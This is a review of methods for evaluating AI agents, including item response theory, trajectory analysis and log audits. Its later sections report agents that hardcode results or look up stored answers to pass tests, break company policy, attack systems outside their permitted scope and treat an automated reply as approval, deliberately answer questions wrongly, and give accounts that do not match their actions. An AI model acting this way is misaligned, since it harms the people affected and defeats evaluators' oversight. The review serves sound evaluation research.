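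Most direct tests of invariance concern personality questionnaires, and the results are poor. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a study in which language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, even where the usual statistic for a questionnaire's consistency was acceptable. Invariance can also fail between AI models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared models answering on behalf of specific people. In the pairs it lists for one set of conditions, between 17 and 22 of the 44 questionnaire items related to the underlying traits differently in the two models. These results show that two AI systems can take the same test without the items working the same way for both, but the figures do not carry over to coding benchmarks, because describing oneself is a different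 task from fixing software.

Whether a score means the same thing for two agents that solve tasks differently therefore depends on what we want to infer from it. C and D can be equivalent if we only want to predict whether they will pass more tasks of the same kind with the same tests. Switching to tests that catch hardcoding would make the tasks much harder for D but no harder for C.

### Few agents, many of them related

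Item response theory may not suit collections of AI agents, because it was developed for exams taken by thousands of people. Agent benchmarks often have more tasks than agents, and the agents are not independent of each other. For example, the 745 agents that Krsteski and colleagues collected combine 343 language models with 221 harnesses, and many of the models come from the same few families.

Testing only a few models makes estimates about individual questions less reliable, but the problem is manageable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their chat models into two halves and picked the 25 questions that best separated strong from weak models in the first half. On one benchmark, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness, meaning how well they separate strong from weak models, in the second half. The figure rose to 68% when the researchers added assumptions that pull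 extreme estimates towards ordinary values. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports checks suggesting that 12 models of varied strength were enough for stable estimates of difficulty alone.

Relatedness between agents is harder to correct for. Standard error formulas treat each agent as independent evidence, but ten versions of one agent may repeat the same strengths and weaknesses. This may have affected one of She and Lin's methods, which grouped questions by their estimated loadings and difficulty and picked one from each group. With 200 questions or more, it did worse than choosing questions at random. She and Lin suggest that versions of one agent may show too few distinct patterns of answers to support reliable estimates.

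The choice of models tested can also change how two abilities appear to be related. Across 4,576 language models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between scores on a mathematics test and a multi-step reasoning test. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. They attribute the difference to model size, since larger models tend to do better on both tests. Both figures are correct for the models measured, but neither shows how the two abilities are related in general. Estimates may also go out of date as agents improve. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, warns that its results may not hold for larger ones.

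Defenders of the Rasch model have a good reply, because the model does not require a representative sample. Take one task of difficulty 0 and another of difficulty 1, and consider only the agents that passed exactly one of the two. According to the model, the one they passed should be the easier task in

1 ÷ (1 + e^(0 − 1)) = 73%

of cases, and θ does not appear in the formula. Strong agents, weak agents and agents from a single developer should all give the same figure. If the model is correct, a peculiar sample makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them.

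Evaluators can therefore test the objection by estimating the difficulties separately for different developers, harnesses or generations of agents and checking whether the results match. The human origin of the method is no reason to reject it if they do. If they differ, a single θ is not measuring the same thing in all the groups, and evaluators should not use it to compare them. In related and encouraging work, She and Lin chose a fixed set of questions using runs of one agent, and the set also worked for five other families of agents without adjustment. This supports using a short test in place of a long one, but it doesn't show that the agents pass the questions in the same way.

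The reply does not apply to models with several skills, because diagnosis models need every combination of skills to occur among the test-takers. Human classes usually contain some students who can do fractions but not decimals, and others who can do decimals but not fractions. If every available agent that can find a fault can also repair it, no benchmark can show from those agents alone that finding and repairing are separate skills.

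## Measuring how an agent works from its trajectories

Item response theory uses only verdicts. The saved trajectories contain much more information, but a benchmark can produce thousands of runs with dozens of steps each, which is too many to read. To compare agents, evaluators first have to turn each trajectory into something they can count.

### From a log to a number

The usual first step is to label every action by type, for example as reading, editing or testing. An evaluator can then calculate what share of an agent's actions belongs to each type and compare the shares between agents. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, does this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It builds on entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how hard it is to guess an action drawn at random from the distribution p. For two agents with action shares p and q,

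JSD = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q).

Suppose agent X spends half of its actions reading files and half editing them, while agent Y spends half reading, a quarter editing and a quarter running tests. Their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits. The average of the two distributions is 50% reading, 37.5% editing and 12.5% testing, which has an entropy of 1.41 bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is this entropy minus the average of the two agents' entropies, or 1.41 − 1.25 = 0.16 bits. It would be 0 if the shares were identical and 1 if the agents had no type of action in common. If an action is equally likely to have come from either agent, the divergence is the average information that its type gives us about which agent took it.

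Shares ignore the order of actions. Suppose two agents each have to change two files. One reads both files, edits both and then runs the tests for both. The other reads, edits and tests one file before it opens the next. Each takes two actions of every type, so the divergence between their shares is 0. Counting transitions, which are pairs of consecutive actions, separates the agents because only the second goes from testing back to reading. The divergence between their transitions is 0.45 bits. Oderinwale captures longer sequences with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring items into a new item. The merging stops when the vocabulary contains 192 items.

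All of these numbers depend on how steps are labelled, and a tool's name often doesn't show what the agent is using it for. An agent can search, edit or test through the same command line. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving all terminal commands one label puts 70% to 80% of the steps in its reference solutions into a single category. Its tool for scoring coding runs, also called AgentLens, labels steps using fixed rules that depend on what the agent has already done. Reading a file counts as exploration early in a run, but as verification if the agent has already edited that file. To check the rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192, and the rules gave the same label for 94% of those.

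Language models are more flexible labellers than fixed rules, but they may not agree with each other. Oderinwale asked four models to judge where an agent's response departed from the correct fix, and they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

### Comparing a run with known solutions

AgentLens goes further than counting and compares each run with other runs that solved the same task. It merges five passing runs into a graph. If two of them begin by searching for the same function and opening the same file, they share those steps in the graph. If one then edits the function and the other edits the code that calls it, the graph branches. Every route from start to finish is a known way to solve the task. Two steps count as equivalent if, for example, they read overlapping lines of the same file. The graph never includes the run being scored.

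Each run then gets a quality score out of 100:

| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| How much of the closest known solution the run covers | 25 |
| Coherence | 25 |
| How many of the known solution's stages the run includes | 18 |
| Whether the stages come in a similar order | 12 |
| Whether the individual steps match, in roughly the right order | 10 |
| Whether the run passed | 10 |

Coherence is the only part of the score that uses neither the known solutions nor the verdict. Moving from exploration to editing, or from editing to verification, counts as a forward move, and going back to exploration after verification counts as a backward move. Apart from a tiny constant,

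coherence = forward ÷ (forward + backward) × (1 − share of transitions that are blind retries).

The agent that handles both files together makes no backward moves, so its coherence is 1. The agent that finishes and tests one file before opening the next makes four forward moves and one backward move, so its coherence is only 0.8, even though many programmers would prefer to work that way.

Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run Ideal if it scores at least 70, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Lucky below 47.

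### One pass in ten

The dataset contains 2,614 runs of eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all in the open-source harness OpenHands. A task needed at least five passing runs for a graph, and 47 tasks had enough. These 47 tasks account for 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed. Of the passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) Solid and 122 (10.7%) Lucky.

| Model | Pass rate (rank) | Lucky share of passes | Average quality of passing runs (rank) |
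|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% (1) | 0.5% | 66.2 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% (2) | 1.0% | 67.4 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% (3) | 18.7% | 56.7 (6) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% (4) | 19.4% | 56.1 (7) |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% (5) | 23.2% | 54.7 (8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% (6) | 15.3% | 58.3 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% (7) | 7.6% | 59.2 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% (8) | 4.1% | 63.4 (3) |

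GPT-4o ranks five places higher by quality than by pass rate. The quality ranking is the same on the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o's higher rank isn't just a result of passing only the easy tasks, where a tidy run is also easier.

The table is less informative about agents with equal scores, because few of these models have similar pass rates. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 have the closest pass rates, and their Lucky shares are almost the same. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 2.5 Pro have pass rates 3 points apart, and GPT-5.3-Codex has twice the Lucky share, but this difference is based on 17 Lucky runs against 8 and could be chance.

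Sahoo and colleagues sorted the 122 Lucky runs by their most prominent feature. In 42, the agent made repeated attempts until one worked. In 41, the fix appeared incomplete. Another 19 were very short and included no verification, 15 took a valid approach that differed from the known solutions, and five, all by GPT-4.1, consisted mostly of unfocused exploration. In one of the GPT-4.1 exploration runs, the agent made a one-line repair to the web framework Django and saw the tests pass at step 43, then spent 57 more steps looking through directories it had already seen. That run used 2.62 million tokens, compared with an average of 34,000 for the short unverified runs.

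Passing runs on the same task can differ widely. On one task from the Python library requests, GPT-4o found the faulty call, repaired it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes, scoring 88. Two other passing runs, by GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-4.1, scored 32 and 22, and Sahoo and colleagues report that neither edited the library's code. The grading tests are supposed to fail until the fault is repaired, so either unrepaired code passed them or the logs are incomplete. In both cases, the low scores helped identify runs that someone should read. This task accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky runs.

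### What the quality score measures

In Sahoo and colleagues' scoring, 65 of the 100 points depend on how closely a run resembles other passing runs of the same task, so a low score mostly means that the agent solved the task in an unusual way. Almost all Lucky runs (99.2%) departed early from the known solutions. The score therefore supports describing Lucky passes as unusual solutions, which is a narrower claim than Sahoo and colleagues' description of them as weak processes that happened to succeed.

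Lucky runs are also not generally more chaotic than Ideal ones. The agent looped back to earlier work in 48% of Ideal runs and 18% of Lucky runs, and repeating cycles appeared in 42% of Ideal runs and 16% of Lucky runs. Some Lucky runs were chaotic, however. When an agent blindly retried the same action, it wasted 11.4 steps in Lucky runs, compared with 2.7 in Ideal runs, and 57 of the 122 Lucky runs contained no verification.

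The cutoff of 47 comes from a different score. Sahoo and colleagues built that score from four components, choosing the weights that best predicted whether each of 278 pilot runs passed. A threshold of 46.4 best separated passing from failing runs. They rounded it up to 47 and applied it to the quality score, which has different components and adds 10 points for passing. They call the cutoff of 70 a reporting convention. Other reasonable cutoffs would change all three percentages, so the 10.7% figure, unlike a pass rate, depends on where the cutoffs are set.

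It is also odd to tune a measure of process to predict results, because a combined score that predicted the verdict perfectly would add nothing to it. The combined score's AUC on the main dataset was 0.766, so a random failing run scores higher than a random passing run about 23% of the time. When a passing run scores like a failing one, the agent may have succeeded by a poor method, or the prediction may be wrong.

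Calling a pass "lucky" implies that the agent would often fail if it tried again, but the score doesn't measure that. Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 very short, unverified passes, including six on a single task from the scikit-learn library. If it almost never fails that task, the six quick repairs look like skill. Evaluators could settle this by running the model on the task many more times and checking whether it passes less often than models with higher quality scores.

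Comparisons between models are more robust than the percentages. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the graphs without runs from the model under evaluation, the eight models kept the same order by quality. With these graphs, 8.3% of passing runs were Lucky, or 9.2% when they also removed Lucky runs from the graphs. All these checks used one harness. Other harnesses use different tool names and commands, and Sahoo and colleagues warn that the labelling rules may need changes before anyone can compare scores across harnesses.

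AgentLens measures how closely a coding run resembles known solutions and how steadily it moves forward. Calling this process quality would require evidence that it predicts something people want, such as reliable repeat performance or better training data. There is some reason to expect that it predicts better training data, since Li and colleagues got better models by training on successful runs ranked by a different measure of structure. Sahoo and colleagues propose a similar experiment for their own score, comparing training on equal numbers of high-quality and randomly chosen passing runs.

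### Recognising agents by their habits

If agents have stable habits, a classifier should be able to identify which agent produced a log, a task researchers call fingerprinting. Oderinwale collected runs of ten coding agents, most built on older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, and trained a classifier on their patterns of actions. The classifier correctly identified the agent in 85.7% of new runs. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time, which implies that the test involved nine of the ten agents. Accuracy barely changed when the classifier was tested on tasks absent from its training data, so it was not simply memorising tasks.

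The 85.7% overstates how easy it is to recognise a model, because the agents used four different harnesses. For example, the classifier almost perfectly recognised Agentless, which follows a fixed routine of locating the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which both ran in the harness SWE-agent, were much harder to recognise, with F1 scores of only 0.20 to 0.30. F1 combines how many of an agent's runs the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that agent. Claude 3.5 diverged by 0.53 bits between two harnesses, about as much as different generations of a model family did (0.52). The closest pair, at 0.25 bits, was a small model and the larger model whose runs it had learned from, so training on another agent's trajectories evidently passes on habits as well as the ability to solve tasks.

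For agents with similar scores, Oderinwale's figures allow two comparisons:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | SWE-agent | SWE-agent | SWE-agent | DARS |
| Tasks resolved | 18.0% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 47.0% |
| Average steps per run | 21.4 | 39.1 | 33.6 | 24.0 |
| At least two searches or file reads before the first edit | 21% | 23% | 97% | 33% |
| Test within five steps of an edit | 85% | 97% | 18% | 86% |
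| Five edits in a row | 21% | 32% | 2% | 8% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o share a harness and resolve almost equally many tasks, but GPT-4o takes nearly twice as many steps. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 differ far more, particularly in how much they look around before editing, but their harnesses also differ, so one can't attribute the contrast to the models. The testing figures may also be partly an artefact of the labels. According to the labels, Claude 4, which resolved the most tasks (59.0%), never ran a test soon after an edit. Oderinwale notes that the newer Claude models do much of their work through the command line, where a test could easily go unlabelled.

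Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, avoided mixing harnesses by running 14 models in the same browser harness. The models answered questions using Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon, while a script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing. A classifier used these records to identify the model, with an average F1 of 0.73 to 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

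On one set of questions, Lugoloobi and colleagues checked whether the classifier was just sorting models by ability. The correlation between a model's accuracy and how easily the classifier identified it was 0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of questions correctly and was identified with an F1 of 0.69, while UI-TARS, a small model specialised for screen control, answered 3% correctly and was identified with an F1 of 0.90. With only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the result rules out a very close relationship between accuracy and identifiability but not a moderate one.

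These fingerprints depend on the setting as well as the model. In a test with six models, a classifier trained on one browser harness and tested on another did about as well as guessing. Training on one website and testing on the other gave an F1 of 0.26 to 0.30, which is above chance but far below the original results. Within a single setting, however, the habits were hard to suppress. When Lugoloobi and colleagues gave four models a fixed browsing procedure, a classifier trained on the new runs still reached an F1 of 0.96.

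### Recognising an agent is not measuring it

A classifier can recognise an agent from any stable difference, even an unimportant one. The most useful features in the browser study concerned timing, such as how long a model paused between clicks. Timing may help a website identify its visitors, but it reveals little about whether an agent bought the right product for a good reason. It may also partly reflect the computers that ran the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the serving software for three models, and the classifier still worked fairly well, but they did not vary the hardware or its location.

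High fingerprinting accuracy therefore shows that agents differ and that the features used contain more information than the score, but it doesn't show how the agents differ or whether the difference matters. A test that gives different results for every pair of agents automatically meets the condition that Cherep and colleagues set for a behavioural test, even though the evaluator learns nothing from it about the property of interest.

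Conversely, a low Jensen-Shannon divergence between two agents' logs doesn't mean the agents are equally safe, because the measure weights actions by how often they occur. If two agents behave identically, except that one deletes a user's file in one of every 1,000 actions, their divergence is only 0.0005 bits. The divergence between Agents X and Y, which differ harmlessly in how much they test, is 300 times as large. Evaluators should count rare but serious actions directly.

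### Does a similar success rate mean similar behaviour?

Oderinwale's two pairs are too few to show how success and behaviour are related in general. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared 100 open-weight models in *Agent Behavior Maps*. Their method places each model on a map without running it on new tasks. They took 500 recorded runs of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, gave every model the history before each recorded action, and calculated the probability the model assigned to that action.

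These probabilities are informative because the environment treats all agents alike. The probability of a whole run is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. If we divide the probability of a run under agent X by its probability under agent Y, the environment's part cancels. What remains is

log (P_X(run) ÷ P_Y(run)) = Σ d, with d = log (π_X(a|h) ÷ π_Y(a|h)),

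where h is the history before action a. Averaging this sum over X's own runs gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For agents that act almost alike, Fujikawa and colleagues show that it is approximately

(average number of steps ÷ 2) × (variance of d over the recorded steps).

Suppose a recorded run has three actions. X gives them probabilities of 80%, 40% and 20%, while Y gives each 40%. With natural logarithms, the values of d are 0.69, 0 and −0.69. Their variance is 0.32, so the estimated divergence is 1.5 × 0.32 = 0.48.

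Most models are not nearly identical, so Fujikawa and colleagues checked the estimate against divergences measured by running eight models. The estimate ranked the 28 pairs of models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.95), but it was typically 7.5 times too large. Distances on the map can therefore show which agents are closer together, but not how far apart they are.

Models that were close on the map tended to have similar success rates. In ALFWorld, predictions based on a model's nearest neighbours correlated at 0.88 with its actual success rate. On MiniWoB++, a set of small browser tasks, the correlation was only 0.28. Some relationship is unavoidable, since two agents that act identically on the same tasks must succeed equally often.

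Inferring behaviour from success is less reliable than the reverse. Fujikawa and colleagues compared each model's neighbours on the map with the models closest to it in success rate. In ALFWorld, the map neighbours acted more like the model than the success-matched models did, even when the researchers considered only neighbours from other model families. Some models with similar success rates therefore act more alike than others, and their success rates cannot be used to tell which. The strength of the effect varied between environments and ways of comparing actions.

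For example, Gemma 4 31B and ten other models all completed one ALFWorld task and received the same verdict, although their routes differed. Four of the five models nearest to Gemma on the map took the same short route, while three of the five closest to it in size took longer ones.

### Grading the path or the result

Describing how agents work is less controversial than rewarding or penalising them for it. The best argument for grading only results, made in Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations, is that people who write checks for a fixed sequence of steps can't anticipate every valid approach.

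AgentLens allows much more variation than a fixed sequence because its graphs combine several solutions, but it can still penalise a valid run that takes an unusual route. On a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, GPT-5.2-Codex wrote a script that reproduced the bug, confirmed the fault, repaired it and tested the repair. The run scored 37 and counted as Lucky because it covered only 11% of the known solution. Sahoo and colleagues recognise such runs as valid, and removing all 15 of them lowers the Lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4%. They also estimate that about 53% of all passing runs were efficient but atypical. A grader that relied on similarity alone would penalise most of those.

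Path graders also build in their designers' preferences. To illustrate how one might reward good habits, Oderinwale wrote one scoring scheme that favours frequent testing and another that favours going straight from an edit to submission:

| | Test-driven scheme | Patch-driven scheme | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.40 | 19.8% |
| Claude 4 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 59.0% |

Both schemes sound reasonable, but they rank the two agents in opposite orders. Oderinwale calls the points "relatively arbitrary" and recommends neither scheme as a standard.

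One of Oderinwale's scoring schemes awards 0.25 of a possible 0.70 points for running a test within five steps of an edit. An agent gets these points even if the test fails and the agent ignores the failure. If developers train agents to earn such points, the agents may learn to imitate good habits without getting the benefit.

Some aspects of the path are still worth grading. The Django run that used 2.62 million tokens for a one-line repair cost its owner money whether or not it passed. An agent that works by trial and error may be harmless in a copy of a code repository but dangerous in a live database, where it can't undo its mistakes. Logs can also contain evidence of cheating and broken rules that is missing from the final result.

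The two sides disagree less than it seems, because these reasons support limits on an agent's behaviour, not a prescribed route. An evaluator can require an agent to stay within a budget, leave certain files alone and run the test suite before submitting, and otherwise let it work as it likes. The evaluator can then use similarity to known solutions to choose which runs to read. Low similarity scores would lead a reader to the runs that passed without an edit on the requests task and to a sound repair on the Sphinx task, and the reader could tell the two cases apart in minutes.

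### Agents' accounts of their own work

Trajectories also contain the agent's own remarks about what it plans to do, is doing and has done. These are much easier to read than a list of commands but are weaker evidence. In the scikit-rf run, for example, the agent described reproducing the fault "via code inspection", and only the commands make it clear that it did so without ever running a script.

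Oderinwale compared agents' accounts with their actions in two ways. The accounts were fairly complete: depending on the model, they mentioned between 75% and 100% of the actions that the agent took. They were less accurate about what they did mention:

| Model | Match between account and actions | Match for shuffled accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 83% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 71% |
| Claude 3.7 | 63% | 62% |
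| Claude 4 | 50% | 54% |

Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 reason at length before acting, but their accounts fitted the agent's actions no better than accounts shuffled between runs did. The test is crude because most coding runs consist of the same few types of action, so even an account of a different run will often match. Still, the result suggests that a long and fluent explanation can contain little information about the particular run.

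Oderinwale also tried to predict whether a run had succeeded by finding the most similar other run and copying its verdict. Matching runs by their structure gave an F1 of 0.35. Matching them by the agents' stated plans gave 0.16, and by the agents' descriptions of what they had done, 0.18. Both of these scores fall within the range of 0.13 to 0.24 for runs chosen at random. Even 0.35 is low, so this experiment gives little support for predicting success from a run's structure or from the agent's own account.

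An evaluator can easily check some of an agent's statements against the log. If an agent claims to have run the tests, the log should show the command. The log can't confirm an agent's stated reasons in the same way, because different reasons can lead to the same command. For example, two agents might both write that they chose a repair because it works for all inputs, when one of them has only written a list of special cases. An evaluator has to try both repairs on new inputs to find out which agent is right.

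## Successes and failures that the score misreads

An agent can describe its own run wrongly, and a grader can misjudge it. People who read a score take a pass to mean that the agent could do the task, and a failure to mean that it couldn't. Neither holds if the agent copied the answer or if the task was impossible. Evaluators can usually detect such cases, but which record they need depends on what went wrong:

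| What happened | Verdict | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent looked up the answer | Pass | The log, which lists the pages and files it opened |
| The agent wrote something that only satisfies the tests | Pass | The submitted work, tried on new inputs |
| The agent broke a rule on the way | Pass or failure | The log, read alongside the rules |
| The agent damaged something that the grader doesn't check | Pass or failure | The full end state, compared with the starting state |
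| The task was impossible, or the grader rejected correct work | Failure | An audit of the task, including a run of the author's own solution |

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the grader's instructions and decision with the log (the saved trajectory). They also point out that nobody can classify a run as cheating without all the instructions and constraints that the agent received.

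### Passing by finding the answer

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs. They searched 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find runs matching a written description, and checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand.

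On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the stored answer eight times, either in the benchmark's own dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, or in a research paper online. Some agents raised their accuracy by guessing from common patterns when they were supposed to search. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, and CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, several agents hardcoded plausible results to pass the tests.

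Eight copied answers would not change most scores much, but a leak can invalidate every run of an agent. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench came with a harness that showed the model worked examples, some of which were real tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found this leak, which the model did not cause, in the logs after they paid for the runs, and they excluded the harness from their results.

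Government evaluators have found the same kinds of behaviour. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, built its own tool for searching logs and found both copied solutions and runs that exploited the grader. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Each test has a defined scope and rules, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action that goes outside them as cheating. A language model searched the logs for attempts. The Decoder lists the rates:

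| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat. The first figure comes from 67 of 475 runs and has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sol may be due to chance. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI suspects that the cheating rate depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. If so, an evaluator can't infer the cheating rate from a capability score.

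Attempts to cheat do not always succeed. AISI reviews logs by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat. Where cheating is common and succeeds, the score depends on how evaluators count it, as METR's three estimates for Sol showed.

The submitted work can also reveal problems that don't involve cheating. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by Whitfill and colleagues (2026) that found the software's maintainers would reject half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench. These defects are in the code, so the log is of little help in finding them.

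### Broken rules and side effects

Both a pass and a fail can hide serious mistakes. In flight-booking tasks, for example, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that paid with the wrong credit card. A web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's card details online. Two agents with the same failure rate could therefore do very different amounts of damage.

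Rule-breaking by an agent that passes is harder to notice, because the end result looks correct. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026) found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database broke company policy even though the final database was correct. For example, an agent might cancel a booking without checking whether the fare allows it. If the fare does allow it, the agent can still pass, and only someone reading the log would notice the missing check.

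In other cases, the end state is a better record than the log. A log contains the agent's commands, but not necessarily everything they changed. An evaluator who compares all files and database entries before and after the run will find an unrequested deletion without having to spot it in the log. This works only for systems that the evaluator can inspect. AISI reports that during a routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the effects reached beyond the test environment.

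AISI has since tested for such behaviour in a simulation. In September 2026 it published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task:

| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
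|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that scope.

Help Net Security does not report how often each model completed its assigned tasks, so we cannot tell whether this example compares agents with equal scores. The two models do differ in ability. In a separate AISI test on a well-defended simulated company network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Sol's lower rate may partly reflect attacks it could not finish. However, AISI also saw more unsanctioned activity of other kinds from Astra, which makes a difference in willingness more plausible.

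OpenAI reports the opposite ranking to AISI's, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The two organisations used different tests, so both results can be correct. A buyer who saw only one of them would draw the wrong general conclusion about which model shows more restraint. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in an update six days after publication, cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

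In the logs, Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An evaluator who counted requests for permission as a sign of caution would have wrongly rated Astra the most cautious of the three.

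### Failing a faulty task

Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs of three benchmarks and found that agents met at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The agents might have failed some of those tasks anyway, so the share of failures caused by obstacles may be lower. Other failures came from contradictory instructions. AssistantBench's instructions were to return nothing if the agent could not find the answer, while the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader marked it as a wrong answer.

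Graders can also reject good work. Kirgis and colleagues note that a scoring error in METR's HCAST tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and that overly strict margins in CORE-Bench understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%. Their own study of τ-bench's airline tasks found that errors and ambiguities had lowered leading agents' pass^5 (the share of tasks passed in all five runs) by nearly 50%. Occasional faults lower pass^5 more than they lower the single-run pass rate. If the simulated customer gives wrong information in one run out of ten, a perfect agent still passes 90% of single runs, but its pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

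An agent can also fail on purpose. Some models refuse tasks, which benchmarks usually record as failures. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a run in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing well would be penalised. Such a run doesn't show what the model knows about physics, and a reader of the log can recognise that the failure was deliberate only if the model wrote down its reasoning.

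The largest audit of failures comes from Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line work. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, used the records from the development of a new version, with 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. No agent had honestly passed 125 of the tasks. Besides ordinary attempts, the records include runs of the author's own solution, runs that submitted nothing, and runs in which an agent had instructions to pass by any available route. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues gave each of the 125 tasks the first label whose condition it met:

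| Condition, in order | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Infrastructure caused at least half of the failures | Limited by infrastructure | 8 |
| Firm evidence shows that a submission can pass by defeating the checker | Passable only by exploit | 4 |
| The author's solution passed every time someone ran it | Certified unsolved | 78 |
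| None of the above | Solvability uncertified | 21 |

Agents have a 0% pass rate on all of these tasks, but for different reasons. On one task, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work. On another, agents made 33 attempts, and the median failed attempt used about 275,000 tokens. The task author's solution to this second task works, so the task may be too hard for current agents.

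The first three rows add up to 26 tasks, so at least 21% of the unsolved tasks had an identified problem. If all 21 uncertified tasks are faulty too, the share is 38%. It could be higher, because the author's solution had run only once for 53 of the 78 certified tasks, and a checker that accepted that solution might still reject a different correct one. However, a broken reference solution doesn't prove that a task is impossible, because an agent might find a better solution than the author did.

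A task that no agent can pass lowers every agent's score by the same amount, so it does not change the ranking. The four tasks that can be passed only through an exploit are worse, because only agents that cheat can gain points on them.

Benchmark designers who look for hard tasks also make this problem worse without meaning to. Suppose that 5% of proposed tasks are impossible because of a fault, and that the designers keep only the tasks that agents fail. The share of faulty tasks among those they keep depends on how good the agents are:

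| Sound tasks that agents solve | Faulty share of the tasks they fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

Suppose 5% of tasks are faulty and agents fail all of them but solve 90% of the sound ones. They then fail 14.5% of all tasks, and faulty tasks account for 34% of those failures. As agents improve, a failure therefore becomes weaker evidence that they lack an ability, unless the designers also get better at removing faulty tasks. The Terminal-Bench team rejected 555 proposed tasks, some for reasons such as ambiguous instructions, but the most common reason was that a task was too easy.

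### Who reads the logs

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that credible evaluation requires log analysis. They argue that better benchmarks would not remove this need, because designers can't anticipate every exploit. They also argue that outcomes miss differences that matter, since an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same outcome as one that never considers it. They acknowledge that log analysis has errors, but say it provides information that outcomes can't and costs far less than running more evaluations.

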